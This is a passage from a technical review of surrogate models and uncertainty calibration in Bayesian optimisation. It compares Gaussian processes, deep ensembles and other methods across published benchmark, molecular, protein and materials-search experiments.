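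They proposed to score the correlations alone. Each candidate model supplies a correlation matrix $C$ for a batch of five inputs, and a reference model supplies the means $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ and standard deviations. With $D_{\text{ref}}$ as the diagonal matrix of those standard deviations, the score is

$$\log N\big(y \mid \mu_{\text{ref}},\; D_{\text{ref}}\, C\, D_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Each candidate serves as the reference in turn, and the batches contain inputs that are strongly correlated under the reference. Wang and colleagues tested the score on data generated from a known GP, for which they could compute the true correlations. Models with more accurate correlations got higher scores.

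They then ranked seven methods on eight standard regression data sets, from 0 for the best to 6 for the worst. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo had an average rank of 1.82, a deep ensemble 1.91 and a GP with a squared-exponential kernel 2.02. The mean-field approximation averaged 4.36 and dropout 4.73, although dropout did well on marginal likelihood. The GP ranked well ahead of the ensemble on a robot-arm data set (1.24 against 2.71) but well behind it on ship-engine data (3.33 against 1.23).

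Wang and colleagues found plain ensembles about as good as a GP, while the testbed found them no better than a single network. The difference probably comes from what each score measures. Wang and colleagues' score substitutes a reference model's standard deviations, which removes most of the penalty for error bars of the wrong size, while the testbed's loss keeps that penalty. An ensemble whose members disagree in the right pattern but by too little would therefore do well on Wang and colleagues' score and badly on the testbed's, as the theory of wide networks leads one to expect. The data also differ, since the regression models trained on a fifth of each data set and the testbed includes problems with only a few points.

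Wen and colleagues replied that joint loss, unlike correlation scores, comes with a guarantee about decisions. It applies when the reward from an action depends on several outcomes and lies between 0 and 1, as when a chemist picks a batch of molecules to test. If the joint prediction has a KL divergence of $d$ from the posterior's, then choosing the action that looks best under it loses at most $\sqrt{2d}$ in reward on average. No such guarantee holds for marginal loss. They add that joint loss also works for classification, while correlation scores work only for regression.

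The guarantee is too loose to be very informative about the methods in the testbed. The exact posterior would have a joint loss no higher than the sampler's 0.947, so the plain ensemble is at least 0.41 nats from it and the ensemble with prior functions at least 0.07. The guarantee's upper bounds on the loss are therefore at least 0.90 for the plain ensemble and 0.37 for the ensemble with prior functions, where the largest possible loss is 1.

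The two sides are closer than they appear on when joint scores are useful. The testbed has only two input dimensions, so ten random inputs often include close neighbours, and joint scores clearly add information there. For inputs with many dimensions, Osband and colleagues accept that random batches would have to be very large for joint scores to distinguish methods in ways that marginal scores do not. On ImageNet they instead build each batch from repeated copies of two randomly chosen images. Wang and colleagues likewise choose strongly correlated inputs. Joint scores are informative when the batch contains related inputs, but they may add little to marginal scores on a random batch of high-dimensional inputs.

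### Data that the model chooses

Most of these comparisons train every method on the same random data and test it on inputs from the same source. In a search, the method collects its own data and acts on the inputs with the most extreme scores. Random data probably make overconfident models look better than they would in a search, much as data from exact Thompson sampling helped the approximations that Phan and colleagues tested.

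An experiment by Foong and colleagues shows how large the difference can be. They used 11,934 records of ship-engine data with 14 input dimensions. Each model started with 5 random points and then added 50 more, each time choosing the point with the highest predicted variance. For comparison, they trained each model on points chosen at random. The table gives the final prediction errors. Always predicting the average would give an error of about 1.

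| Model | One hidden layer, own choice | One hidden layer, random | Four hidden layers, own choice | Four hidden layers, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GP of the infinitely wide network | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Mean-field approximation | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Dropout | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

With random data, the one-layer mean-field network looks only slightly worse than the GP. But when each model chooses its own data, the GP's error falls by two thirds and the mean-field network's rises sixfold. The records form clusters, and the mean-field network never samples from many of these clusters, including all those nearest the centre, where its variance is too low.

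That experiment did not include an ensemble, but Wang and colleagues used ensembles to choose data in a related test. Each method selected batches expected to be informative about a known set of test inputs, and a separate, fixed model made the predictions, so only the selection varied. Ensembles, GPs and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo generally selected better data than dropout and the mean-field approximation did. But each run began with a random fifth of the data set and added only another tenth, so the experiment did not test the early stage of a search, when a model has few observations and plain ensembles did worst on the testbed.

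Wang and colleagues also found that better variance estimates did not lead to better choices when methods picked the points with the highest variance, which is what the expected-information-gain rule does when noise is constant. Even when the variance is estimated perfectly, this rule tends to select points at the edge of the input space, which matter little for the test inputs.

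## Experiments in Bayesian optimisation and in the search for molecules and materials

The ship-engine test by Foong and colleagues let models choose their own data, but it included no ensemble and did not reward finding a good outcome. In Bayesian optimisation experiments, a surrogate model guides the search for the best input, and the score measures how close the search gets to it. Two broad comparisons of this kind disagreed about ensembles. One found them nearly as good as GPs or better, while the other found them relatively poor.

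### Two rankings that disagree

*On the Role of Model Uncertainties in Bayesian Optimization* (Foldager, Jordahn and colleagues, 2023) compared a GP, a deep ensemble of ten networks, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and two mean-field networks of different sizes. The objectives were 128 standard test functions with one to ten inputs, and six tasks that tune the settings of machine-learning models such as image classifiers. Each search measured ten random points and then chose 90 more, one at a time. Foldager and colleagues repeated the search from 20 random starts for each test function and 100 for each tuning task. The paper defines total regret as the sum, over the steps of the search, of the gap between the best outcome found so far and the true optimum.

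They used UCB, Thompson sampling and a third rule called expected improvement. Expected improvement is the average amount by which the value at $x$ would exceed the best outcome so far, counting any shortfall as zero:

$$\big(\mu(x) - y_{\text{best}}\big)\,\Phi(z) + \sigma(x)\,\varphi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu(x) - y_{\text{best}}}{\sigma(x)}.$$

Here $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative distribution function and the density of a standard normal variable. In the one-observation GP example, with an observed outcome of 1, the score is 0.134 at $x = 0.5$ and 0.104 at $x = 2$, so the rule picks $x = 0.5$. If every standard deviation doubled, the scores would be 0.32 and 0.43, and the rule would pick $x = 2$. If every standard deviation halved, the scores would be 0.045 and 0.008. Expected improvement therefore depends on the scale of the standard deviations, as UCB does, but it has no multiplier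 that a user could tune to correct an ensemble's overconfidence.

The table gives mean total regret, where lower is better.

| Acquisition function | GP, test functions | Ensemble, test functions | GP, tuning | Ensemble, tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected improvement | 13.2 | 21.7 | 1.54 | 0.90 |
| UCB | 12.8 | 21.1 | 1.52 | 0.92 |
| Thompson sampling | 28.7 | 22.1 | 1.75 | 1.03 |
| Average of the three | 18.3 | 21.7 | 1.60 | 0.95 |
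| Random choice | 67.1 | 67.3 | 2.70 | 2.78 |

On the test functions, the two surrogates differed more under each individual rule than they did on average. With expected improvement or UCB, the GP's regret was about 39% lower than the ensemble's. With Thompson sampling, the GP did worse than the ensemble, although both ended with equally good outcomes. This may be because a function drawn from a GP varies in every unexplored direction, so its maximum often lies far from the data, whereas Thompson sampling with an ensemble acts on only one of ten fitted networks. The ensemble's regret hardly changed from rule to rule.

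On the tuning tasks, the ensemble had lower regret than the GP under every rule, by about 41% on average, although its calibration error was 2.6 times the GP's. This is the clearest support so far for the claim by Caron and colleagues that an ensemble can guide exploration without a GP's coverage. Chance does not explain the gap. Random choice ignores the surrogate, so its five results differ only by chance, and they range from 2.59 to 2.78. But there were only six tuning tasks. Repeating each one 100 times gives a precise average for those six but little information about other tasks.

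The random forest came third on the test functions, with an average regret of 38.6, and second on tuning, with 1.17. The mean-field networks were usually worse than random choice.

*A Study of Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates for Bayesian Optimization* (Li, Rudner and Wilson, 2023) compared a GP with six surrogates built on neural networks. These included Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a less computationally demanding stochastic-gradient sampler, an ensemble of five networks, a deep kernel and an infinitely wide network. All the searches used expected improvement. The main problems were six test functions and six applied tasks, among them aligning the mirrors of an optical interferometer and setting the power and tilt of cell towers. Each search ran ten times.

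No surrogate was best on every problem. On the test functions, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was usually the best way to fit a finite network and performed about as well as the GP. The ensemble consistently did worse, and on two of the functions it levelled off at clearly lower values. On the applied tasks, the GP did best on the cell-tower and lunar-lander controller problems, while network surrogates did best on a pest-control problem with 25 categorical inputs. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo generally beat the ensemble there as well.

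### What could explain the disagreement

Li and colleagues attribute the ensembles' failures to a lack of data. With few observations, they argue, there are few distinct regions of good weights, so members with different random starts end up in similar regions. On a toy problem, their ensembles became less uncertain as they removed training points, the opposite of what exploration needs. On one of the test functions where ensembles had failed, when data were few, the training loss stayed relatively flat along the straight line between two members' weights, and the members' weight vectors pointed in more similar directions.

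The weight measurements are indirect evidence, since very different weights can represent the same function. A weight penalty could also produce the same pattern. Li and colleagues trained each member with a penalty that pulls its weights toward zero, and the two-weight example in the theory of randomised priors showed that such a penalty removes disagreement in every direction the data do not constrain. A randomised prior would help in that case, but they did not try one.

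They also ran a test with more data, starting with 2,000 observations and going on to 3,000, on a function with 200 inputs that was drawn from a random neural network. The ensemble improved greatly, and network surrogates in general beat the GP. This fits their explanation, but the result comes from a single problem, and they note that standard benchmarks rarely go beyond about 600 observations.

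A lack of data cannot by itself explain why the two studies disagree, because the ensembles of Foldager and colleagues did well with only 10 to 100 observations. The set-ups also differed in other ways:

| | Foldager and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble members | 10 | 5 | Li and colleagues varied the number and got similar results on many problems |
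| Data for each member | No subsampling mentioned | A random 80% | Untested |
| Choices per round | 1 | 1 to 50 | Li and colleagues varied this, and the general trends held |
| Network | Two hidden layers | Three hidden layers of 128 units | Li and colleagues tried two layers of 50, and the ranking mostly held |
| Acquisition function | Three rules | Expected improvement | The ensemble's regret hardly changed between rules |
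| GP kernel | Squared-exponential | Matérn | Li and colleagues tried both, and the better one depended on the problem |
| Objectives | Test functions and tuning | Test functions and applied tasks | Neither study ran the other's problems |

The effect of subsampling is the obvious gap in the evidence. With ten starting points, each member trains on eight, so the chance that at least one of five members is trained without the best point found so far is $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67%. Leaving out data makes the members' predictions differ more, which could help exploration, but it also makes each member less accurate. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that random resampling hurt performance, and the harm is probably greater with only ten starting points.

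The studies also compared ensembles with different methods. Foldager and colleagues called ensembles strong relative to random forests and mean-field networks, while Li and colleagues called them poor relative to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and infinitely wide networks. Both studies found that the GP outperformed the ensemble on test functions searched with expected improvement, the setting they share. The tuning tasks are therefore the main unexplained difference.

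The most likely explanation for those results is the objective itself. A standard kernel is stationary, so it assumes the function varies equally fast everywhere. Li and colleagues note that a model's loss can behave very differently in one range of its settings than in another. They illustrate this with a one-dimensional function that varies much more between $-2$ and 2 than elsewhere. After 20 steps a GP was stuck at a local maximum, while Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the infinitely wide network had found the global maximum. An ensemble of networks is not stationary either, which could give it the same advantage on tuning. Nobody has checked this by running both studies' ensembles on the same tasks.

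### Infinitely wide networks and deep kernels

The infinitely wide network that Li and colleagues tested is a GP whose kernel is of the same kind as $k_0$ in the theory of wide networks and stays fixed during the search. It was slightly worse than an ordinary GP on the test functions, most of which have few inputs, but it was the best surrogate on problems with many inputs. These included random polynomials, functions drawn from random networks, and the task of choosing all the weights, more than 6,000, of a small image classifier. Li and colleagues suggest that such networks could become a standard surrogate.

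Functions drawn from a network favour a network kernel by design, although polynomials do not. The ordinary GP may also have been at a disadvantage because of its length-scale. Li and colleagues scaled every input to lie between 0 and 1 and used a prior that favours length-scales of about 0.5. Two random points are typically about 0.58 apart with two inputs and 4.1 apart with 100. At a length-scale of 0.5, the Matérn kernel gives them a correlation of 0.44 with two inputs and about two millionths with 100, so in the larger space each observation carries almost no information about most other points. Fitting can lengthen the scale, but may not do so enough when the search has few data. In *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs*, Wang-Henderson, Kaufman and colleagues (2025) increased the length-scale of a GP baseline with the square root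 of the number of inputs, which keeps the correlation between typical points constant. A GP set up this way might have done better on the large problems.

In the wide-network limit, the spread of an ordinary ensemble can be close to the posterior variance for $k_0$, so if the five-member ensembles had behaved like that limit, they should have explored about as well as the infinitely wide network. Their results were much weaker, which suggests that finite width, the weight penalty, subsampling or the small number of members matters a good deal. Li and colleagues varied only the number of members and the size of the network, and neither made much difference.

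The evidence on deep kernels is mixed. Li and colleagues describe them as competitive with networks that have a posterior over all their weights, but rank them among the weaker surrogates overall. Deep kernels matched the GP on two test functions with two inputs but did badly on the ten-input Ackley function, which has many local optima. Li and colleagues also trained deep kernels with the conditional marginal likelihood, which Wilson and colleagues recommend for reducing overfitting, and found no clear advantage over the ordinary marginal likelihood.

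### Pairing one model's mean with another's uncertainty

A search can perform poorly because the surrogate's mean predictions or its uncertainty estimates are bad, and ranking surrogates does not show which is the cause. To tell the two apart, Li and colleagues built hybrids that take the mean from one model and the uncertainty from another.

They first mixed the means and uncertainties of a GP and a network sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. On problems with few inputs, the GP's mean and uncertainty worked best together, and replacing the sampled network's mean or uncertainty with the GP's did not improve it much. On problems with more inputs, the best surrogate combined the network's mean with the GP's uncertainty. They then combined the mean of an infinitely wide network with the GP's uncertainty. This hybrid beat the plain GP on a diverse set of problems, which suggests that the GP's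 weakness was its mean. The exception was the problem with more than 6,000 inputs, where the infinitely wide network also had the better uncertainty.

These results help explain how a model with better error bars can still do worse in a search. If the predicted mean is poor, a well-sized standard deviation indicates only how wrong the mean might be, and the search has to use measurements to find out where it is wrong. None of the hybrids used an ensemble. Combining an ensemble's mean with a GP's uncertainty, and a GP's mean with an ensemble's uncertainty, would show whether ensembles do poorly in small searches because their members agree too much or because their predictions are inaccurate. Caron and colleagues' claim concerns the members' disagreement, so this experiment would test it most directly.

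### Simulated searches and replays

Searches for proteins, molecules and materials come in three kinds. In a simulation, a program computes each outcome. In a replay, researchers hide the outcomes in an existing data set and reveal them one by one as the algorithm selects candidates. In a live search, someone makes and measures each candidate the algorithm proposes. Simulations and replays let researchers test many surrogates and repeat each search many times, but in a replay the algorithm can only choose among candidates already measured.

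In *Effective Surrogate Models for Protein Design with Bayesian Optimization*, Gruver, Stanton and colleagues (2021) simulated protein design starting from three data sets of protein sequences. They defined three scores on each: how often one particular pair of neighbouring amino acids occurs, the output of a network trained on all the real measurements, and a computed folding energy. With each surrogate, they used the UCB rule to choose 100 sequences in each of 20 rounds. Ensembles of convolutional or recurrent networks, which read the amino-acid sequence directly, found the best sequences and did so fastest, beating a GP with a kernel for comparing strings and a GP on features from a pretrained language model.

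To find out why, Gruver and colleagues trained the surrogates on early batches from an optimiser and tested them on later batches, where the scores were higher. This resembles a search, in which the candidates steadily move away from the first data. The GPs and the models built on pretrained features ranked familiar sequences well enough and were well calibrated on them, but their rankings and calibration got much worse on the later batches, whereas those of the ensembles that took sequences directly as input did not.

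An ensemble of networks on the same pretrained features also did poorly under the shift. It has the same input as the feature-based GP and differs mainly in how it represents uncertainty, so the advantage seems to come more from networks that take the raw sequence as input than from ensembling. In an illustration on the folding-energy score, the GP was better calibrated than the ensemble far from the data because its variance was higher there, but its errors also grew faster. The ensemble's better predictions appear to have mattered more than its worse error bars.

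A GP with a different kernel might have closed the gap. *Bayesian Optimization for Protein Sequence Design* argues for returning to GPs with kernels designed for sequences, because protein language models handle uncertainty poorly and are hard to fine-tune on small data sets.

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for protein engineering* simulated active learning on measured proteins, starting from 10% of the training data and adding more according to each model's uncertainty. Most models performed only relatively slightly differently with all of the data than with 10%, and many levelled off early. When even the full data set improves a model only a little, choosing the order in which it gets the data cannot improve it by more, so such a test hardly distinguishes good uncertainty estimates from bad ones.

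### Choosing compounds in batches

Drug chemists usually make and test compounds in batches, so the correlations between predictions matter. Wang-Henderson and colleagues therefore scored whole batches, using epinets, which can generate thousands of joint predictions from one network. One score is the expected value of the best compound in the batch, which favours batches whose members could succeed for different reasons. The other is the probability that the batch contains the best compound overall.

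Estimating such scores takes many joint samples. For the expected best compound, they found that the error became negligible once the number of samples was proportional to the square of the batch size, or on the order of 625 samples for 25 compounds. A ten-member ensemble supplies only ten joint samples, while an epinet produced 5,000 for 50,000 compounds in 13 seconds on one graphics processor.

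They replayed a search for inhibitors of EGFR, a protein targeted by several cancer drugs. The pool had 13,201 known inhibitors and about 33,000 computer-generated decoys. Each search started with 100 compounds, chosen to exclude those most similar to the most potent compound, and added 25 more in each of 50 rounds. The epinets differed in their prior functions. The table gives results for the expected-best score, random choice and a greedy search, which always takes the compounds with the highest predictions.

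| Search | Potency of the ten best compounds (1 = best in the pool) | Improvement over random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.830 | 1.0× |
| Greedy | 0.869 | 2.8× |
| Epinet, linear prior | 0.897 | 5.9× |
| Epinet, prior on random wave-like features | 0.904 | 7.1× |
| Epinet, pretrained prior | 0.913 | 9.0× |

The potency scale is logarithmic, so the small differences in the middle column correspond to large differences in concentration. The best epinet matched the greedy search's best compound in about a fifth as many rounds. In separate tests on synthetic data, the three kinds of epinet had almost the same marginal loss but clearly different joint losses, with the linear prior worst and the pretrained one best. The search results follow the same order, which supports Wen and colleagues' view that joint accuracy predicts decision quality.

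Wang-Henderson and colleagues labelled the decoys, about 70% of the pool, with a function drawn from a GP, and trained the pretrained prior on functions from a similar GP, which gave that prior an advantage. The linear and random-feature priors had no such advantage and still beat the greedy search at the end, although the linear one showed no gain when measured over the whole search with the other batch score. The results are good evidence that joint predictions help choose batches, but they do not show how an epinet compares with a GP or a deep ensemble, because the search included neither.

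Another experiment replayed a search through 50,000 compounds from a company's own library, starting from 5,000 measurements. Cutting the number of joint samples from 5,000 to 100 and then to 10 made the search less efficient. This suggests that the usual five or ten ensemble members are too few for batch rules that rely on joint samples, even if each member is a perfectly good draw from the posterior.

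### When the choice of target matters more

*Prediction targets and surrogate models for active learning of spinel oxygen carriers* (Juhlin Onbeck, Staničić and colleagues, 2026) directly compares surrogates in a search for metal oxide compositions that release as much oxygen per unit of mass as possible. These oxides release oxygen to burn a fuel and then take it up again from air, so the carbon dioxide comes out unmixed with nitrogen. A machine-learned model of atomic forces supplied the energies in place of laboratory measurements.

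Juhlin Onbeck and colleagues compared a GP, a deep ensemble and a network with dropout, starting each from the same 1,000 compositions and running every version five times. In each of 20 rounds, the surrogate scored 25,000 generated candidates by drawing one random sample from its prediction for each, and the program evaluated the ten with the highest scores. All three surrogates performed almost identically when they predicted the oxygen capacity directly.

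Changing what the models predicted made a much larger difference. The capacity depends on a set of energies, so the search could predict those energies and then convert them to a capacity. This raised the mean capacity of the chosen materials by 0.65 to 0.81 percentage points and produced 279 of the 281 finds at or above 6% by mass. Every run that predicted energies beat every run that predicted the capacity without further correction.

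A simpler correction also helped. Each composition's mass sets its maximum capacity, but a random draw from a direct prediction can exceed it. Capping the draws at this maximum closed most of the gap for the GP and about a third of it for the ensemble, so some of the uncapped searches' measurements probably went to materials with physically impossible scores. The cap rules out such scores, whereas better error bars would only make them less common.

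This result favours the claim that a surrogate that needs less computation can be good enough, but dropout, which did as well as the GP here, did far worse than a GP when choosing its own data in the ship-engine test. Starting with 1,000 observations may have spared the ensemble and the dropout network the early stage at which overconfidence does most damage. This search may also need little exploration. Light elements raise the capacity per unit of mass, and every search moved toward compositions rich in lithium and aluminium, a trend that any reasonable model can learn from 1,000 examples.

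Many searches over molecules are larger still. *Domain-Adapted Molecular Language Models for Efficient Search of Make-on-Demand Libraries* (2026) covers budgets of 1,000 and 20,000 experiments, in batches of 50 and 1,000. At 20,000 observations, an exact GP becomes slow to fit. Li and colleagues blame the poor performance of ensembles on a shortage of data, which is much less of a concern at that size. *Frugal Bayesian Optimization* (2026) compares surrogates on problems from mechanics to the tuning of neural networks. It reports that, as the number of observations grows, surrogates designed to save computation match or beat the others while using a fraction of the computation.

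### Live experiments

A laboratory usually runs a search only once, so the average of many replays is a poor guide to what it can expect. Cotet and Krawczuk (2025), in *Why risk matters for protein binder design*, compared 72 combinations of sequence encoding, surrogate and acquisition function on 11 protein-binding data sets. They therefore judged each combination by its risk of a disappointing campaign as well as by its early performance against random choice.

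Gruver and colleagues followed their simulations with a live test on green fluorescent protein, aiming to widen the gap between the wavelengths at which it absorbs and emits light. An ensemble of convolutional networks with the UCB rule proposed 30 variants, and a control arm of 10 variants used random scores instead. The average gap grew by 59 nanometres in the ensemble's arm and 37 in the control arm. Brightness, which a useful protein needs, fell to about 14% of its starting value with the ensemble and 43% in the control. The test is weak evidence for the value of the ensemble's uncertainty estimates, because random scores produced nearly two thirds of the improvement and there was only one batch.

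*Cell-Free Protein Synthesis* used an ensemble to redesign a protease, an enzyme that cuts proteins. The researchers made the variants without living cells, which speeds up testing. In the first round, they measured the starting enzyme and 48 variants with random changes at three positions, out of 8,000 possible combinations. They then trained five networks, each on a random 90% of these data, and used Thompson sampling to propose 32 variants for the second round. The software came from *Active learning-assisted directed evolution* (Yang, Lal and colleagues, 2025), which compared GPs, deep kernels and ensembles for protein engineering. The set-up had 49 observations, subsampled training data and only five functions to supply 32 proposals. These are most of the conditions under which theory and the experiments of Li and colleagues suggest there will be too little exploration.

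Other laboratories have chosen a GP for that reason. *Active-learning-guided optimization of cell-free systems for genome-wide transcriptomic profiling* describes a search for a good chemical mixture for running gene expression outside cells. The laboratory first compared a GP with a random forest, boosted decision trees and a single neural network on limited data. The GP gave the most robust predictions and reliable uncertainty, so the laboratory used it to design the later plates of experiments, at first with a UCB rule whose balance between exploration and exploitation was adjusted by hand. This choice agrees with *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026), a review that warns that neural and ensemble surrogates can overfit small data sets and recommends them for inputs with many dimensions or rich historical data.

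The comparison in the gene-expression study tested prediction and did not include an ensemble, so it cannot show which surrogate would have found the better mixture. The fluorescent-protein and protease experiments did not run a GP alongside the ensemble. Splitting each plate between GP and ensemble proposals would compare the two directly without extra measurements.

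## Experiments that change the calibration and watch the search

The deep ensemble beat the GP on the tuning tasks despite its worse calibration, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of calibration, because the two surrogates also predict different means. A better test keeps the same surrogate and changes only its error bars. In most such experiments, better calibration helped the search little. The gains were clearest in searches that started from only three or four observations.

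### A correlation that reverses

Foldager and colleagues measured calibration error on 5,000 random test inputs as the squared gap between stated and observed frequency, averaged over 20 levels. On the tuning tasks, the ensemble's error was 0.037, which corresponds to a typical gap of 19 percentage points, and the GP's was 0.014, which corresponds to a gap of 12. Across all surrogates and acquisition functions, the correlation between calibration error and total regret was 0.28 on the test functions and 0.42 on the tuning tasks, so surrogates with worse calibration tended to have higher regret. When they controlled for the type of surrogate, the correlations fell to −0.06 and −0.24.

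The positive correlations come from differences between model types. On the tuning tasks, the two mean-field networks had calibration errors above 0.10 and total regrets of about 3 or more, while the GP, the random forest and the ensemble all had errors below 0.04 and regrets below 1.7. Pooling these groups gives an upward trend even if there is none within any type, an effect known as Simpson's paradox.

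Within types, the correlation of −0.06 is indistinguishable from zero, while −0.24 means that worse-calibrated searches did slightly better (p = 0.026). One likely reason is that the search itself affects calibration. On the test functions, a GP had a calibration error of 0.005 when it measured random inputs, 0.010 with Thompson sampling and 0.016 with expected improvement. Its total regret fell from 67.1 to 28.7 to 13.2 in the same order. Spreading measurements over the whole input space improves measured calibration, because the data then resemble the random test inputs, but it leaves fewer measurements near the optimum.

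Lee and colleagues found a stronger version of this pattern in 2026. They compared 15 surrogates on nine tasks that combined many approximate measurements with a few accurate ones. The correlation between calibration error and final regret was negative on every task, from −0.88 to −0.08, and the well-calibrated GPs did worst on the molecular tasks. But the other eleven surrogates were neural networks that by default chose the best prediction and ignored their own standard deviations, so their calibration probably had no influence on their choices. Calibration error was also computed on the approximate measurements, but regret on the accurate ones. In a more controlled comparison that changed only the networks' activation function, calibration error stayed at 0.30 while regret was 0.39 with one function and 0.58 with the other, so something other than calibration caused the difference.

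### Multiplying every standard deviation

To test whether calibration affects the search, Foldager and colleagues multiplied every standard deviation by a constant $c$ between 0.0001 and 100 throughout the search. They used expected improvement on the six tuning tasks, with 40 random starts each. Every surrogate had its lowest calibration error at a $c$ above 1, so all were overconfident before scaling.

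The value of $c$ that gave the best calibration did not give the lowest regret. Raising $c$ above 1 quickly increased the regret of nearly every surrogate, although the GP improved slightly at first. Lowering $c$ below 1 did much less harm. The GP and the ensemble were fairly robust to it, and the random forest even seemed to benefit. The ensemble's robustness to lower $c$ is encouraging because ensembles are usually overconfident.

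Foldager and colleagues caution that scaling also shifts the balance between exploration and exploitation. Expected improvement has no exploration multiplier of its own, so $c$ acts as one. An overconfident model with the ordinary rule makes the same choices as a well-calibrated model with a greedier rule. The experiment may therefore show only that these six tasks reward greedy search, which would be little evidence about the effect of calibration on a task that needs more exploration.

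At both extremes the searches behaved more like random choice. In the one-observation GP example with $c = 100$, the scores at $x = 0.5$ and $x = 2$ are about 19 and 39, nearly proportional to the standard deviations, so the predicted mean hardly matters. With $c = 0.001$, both predicted means are hundreds of standard deviations below the best outcome, and a computer rounds both scores to zero, so the rule cannot rank the candidates.

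The tuning searches were robust to small $c$, which seems to conflict with the two-armed simulation by Phan and colleagues, where overconfidence did serious harm. But their agent used Thompson sampling and started from a misleading prior. The tuning searches started from ten random measurements, which would often correct a misleading initial estimate.

The experiment also tests only errors of scale. No value of $c$ reproduces the wrong ranking that results when an ensemble's members all agree in a region without data.

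### Recalibration during the search

Recalibration estimates the correction from data instead of trying many constants. The usual method, which Kuleshov and others proposed in 2018, fits an increasing curve that maps stated to observed frequencies on held-out observations. If outcomes fall below the model's 90% quantile only 80% of the time, the method replaces that quantile with a higher one. For Gaussian predictions, the corrected quantile is the same number of standard deviations from the mean at every input. Recalibrating them this way therefore resembles setting the UCB multiplier automatically, and like the constant $c$, it cannot correct a wrong ranking of inputs by uncertainty.

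A search has no spare data for recalibrating the model, so Deshpande and Kuleshov (2021), in *Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation Improves Bayesian Optimization*, used leave-one-out cross-validation, which removes each observation in turn, refits the model to the rest and checks its prediction for the missing one. Foldager and colleagues applied this procedure at every step on the tuning tasks. The results below are averaged over three acquisition functions.

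| Surrogate | Calibration error, before | Calibration error, after | Total regret, before | Total regret, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GP | 0.014 | 0.015 | 1.60 | 1.84 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.042 | 0.95 | 1.15 |
| Random forest | 0.014 | 0.011 | 1.17 | 1.19 |
| Mean-field network, small | 0.103 | 0.094 | 3.49 | 4.95 |
| Mean-field network, larger | 0.109 | 0.107 | 2.98 | 3.02 |

Total regret rose for all five surrogates, and by more than four standard errors for the GP and the ensemble. The recalibration procedure left those two slightly worse calibrated on the independent test inputs, so their higher regret is not evidence that good calibration does harm. The small mean-field network is a better test of the causal question because its calibration improved, yet its regret still rose by 42%.

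Recalibration widened the GP's predictions by only about 10% on average. A slightly wider GP did no worse in the scaling experiment, so the average widening probably didn't raise the recalibrated GP's regret. The more likely cause is that the corrections varied erratically from step to step.

Deshpande and Kuleshov had reported gains from recalibration. They used a GP to search the one-dimensional Forrester function from three starting points that missed the best region. The ordinary GP's intervals were too narrow, and its search never sampled that region. Recalibration widened the intervals, and the search found the optimum. Over five repetitions, the average minimum found was −4.98 with recalibration and −0.99 without it. The recalibrated search also found lower minima on test functions with two and ten inputs. Across seven further tasks, recalibration made a measure of how quickly the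 search progressed clearly better on three, left it nearly unchanged on two and made it slightly or clearly worse on two.

Their own sensitivity test, which varied the number of starting points on the Forrester function, explains much of the disagreement with Foldager and colleagues. The area under the search curve is lower when a search finds good values sooner.

| Starting points | Repetitions in which recalibration did better | Area, recalibrated | Area, ordinary |
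|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80% | 0.281 | 0.345 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.056 | 0.061 |
| 7 | 40% | 0.072 | 0.074 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.083 | 0.082 |

The gain disappears by ten starting points, which is the number Foldager and colleagues used. Even the gains from three or four points are uncertain. If each percentage comes from five repetitions, 80% means four wins out of five, and five flips of a fair coin give at least four heads 19% of the time.

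Deshpande and Kuleshov also argue theoretically that if a model's quantiles all have the right frequencies, its average prediction is right for any outcome that cannot be negative. This is not true in general. Suppose inputs A and B are equally common. At A the model predicts a value spread evenly between 0 and 4, but the true values are spread evenly between 2 and 4. At B it predicts 0 to 6, but the true values are spread evenly between 0 and 3. Outcomes always land in the upper half of the prediction at A and in the lower half at B, so over both inputs every quantile has exactly its stated frequency. Yet the model's average prediction is 2.5 and the true average is 2.25. A search for the highest value would also pick B, whose true mean is 1.5, over A, whose true mean is 3, even though the model is perfectly calibrated on average.

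### What twenty observations can show

Foldager and colleagues attribute the failure of recalibration to small samples. Suppose a model is perfect, and count how many of $N$ independent outcomes fall below its $p$-quantile. Each outcome does so with probability $p$, so the count has variance $Np(1-p)$. Dividing the count by $N$ gives the observed frequency $\hat p$, whose variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}[\hat p] = \frac{Np(1-p)}{N^2} = \frac{p(1-p)}{N}.$$

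With $N = 20$ and $p = 0.9$, the observed frequency has variance 0.0045 and standard deviation 0.067. The expected count is 18 out of 20, but a perfectly calibrated model gives 16 or fewer 13% of the time, which looks like overconfidence, and 20 out of 20 another 12% of the time, which looks like underconfidence. Recalibration would wrongly adjust the model in both cases. The check can also miss real faults. If the standard deviations are about a third too small, the true frequency is 80%, but the count is still 18 or more 21% of the time.

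Reducing the standard deviation of $\hat p$ to one percentage point takes 900 observations. The average calibration error also depends on sample size. Foldager and colleagues prove that even a perfectly calibrated model has an expected error proportional to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of observations. With their 20 levels and 20 observations, this expected error is about 0.008, more than half of the error they measured for the GP on a test set of 5,000.

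These figures assume independent outcomes, but a search chooses inputs close to one another, so its errors tend to occur together. If every pair of hits and misses has correlation $\rho$, the variance of $\hat p$ is larger by a factor of $1 + (N-1)\rho$. With $\rho = 0.2$ and $N = 20$, that factor is 4.8, so the 20 observations are worth about four independent ones and the standard deviation of $\hat p$ rises to 0.15.

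Leave-one-out checks on the chosen inputs also test the wrong predictions. Suppose a GP with the earlier example's kernel is fitted to observations at $x = 0$ and $x = 0.1$. Leaving out the observation at 0.1 checks a prediction whose standard deviation is 0.14, because there is a neighbour close by. The search depends on the standard deviation of 0.97 at $x = 2$, and the check gives no evidence about whether that value is right.

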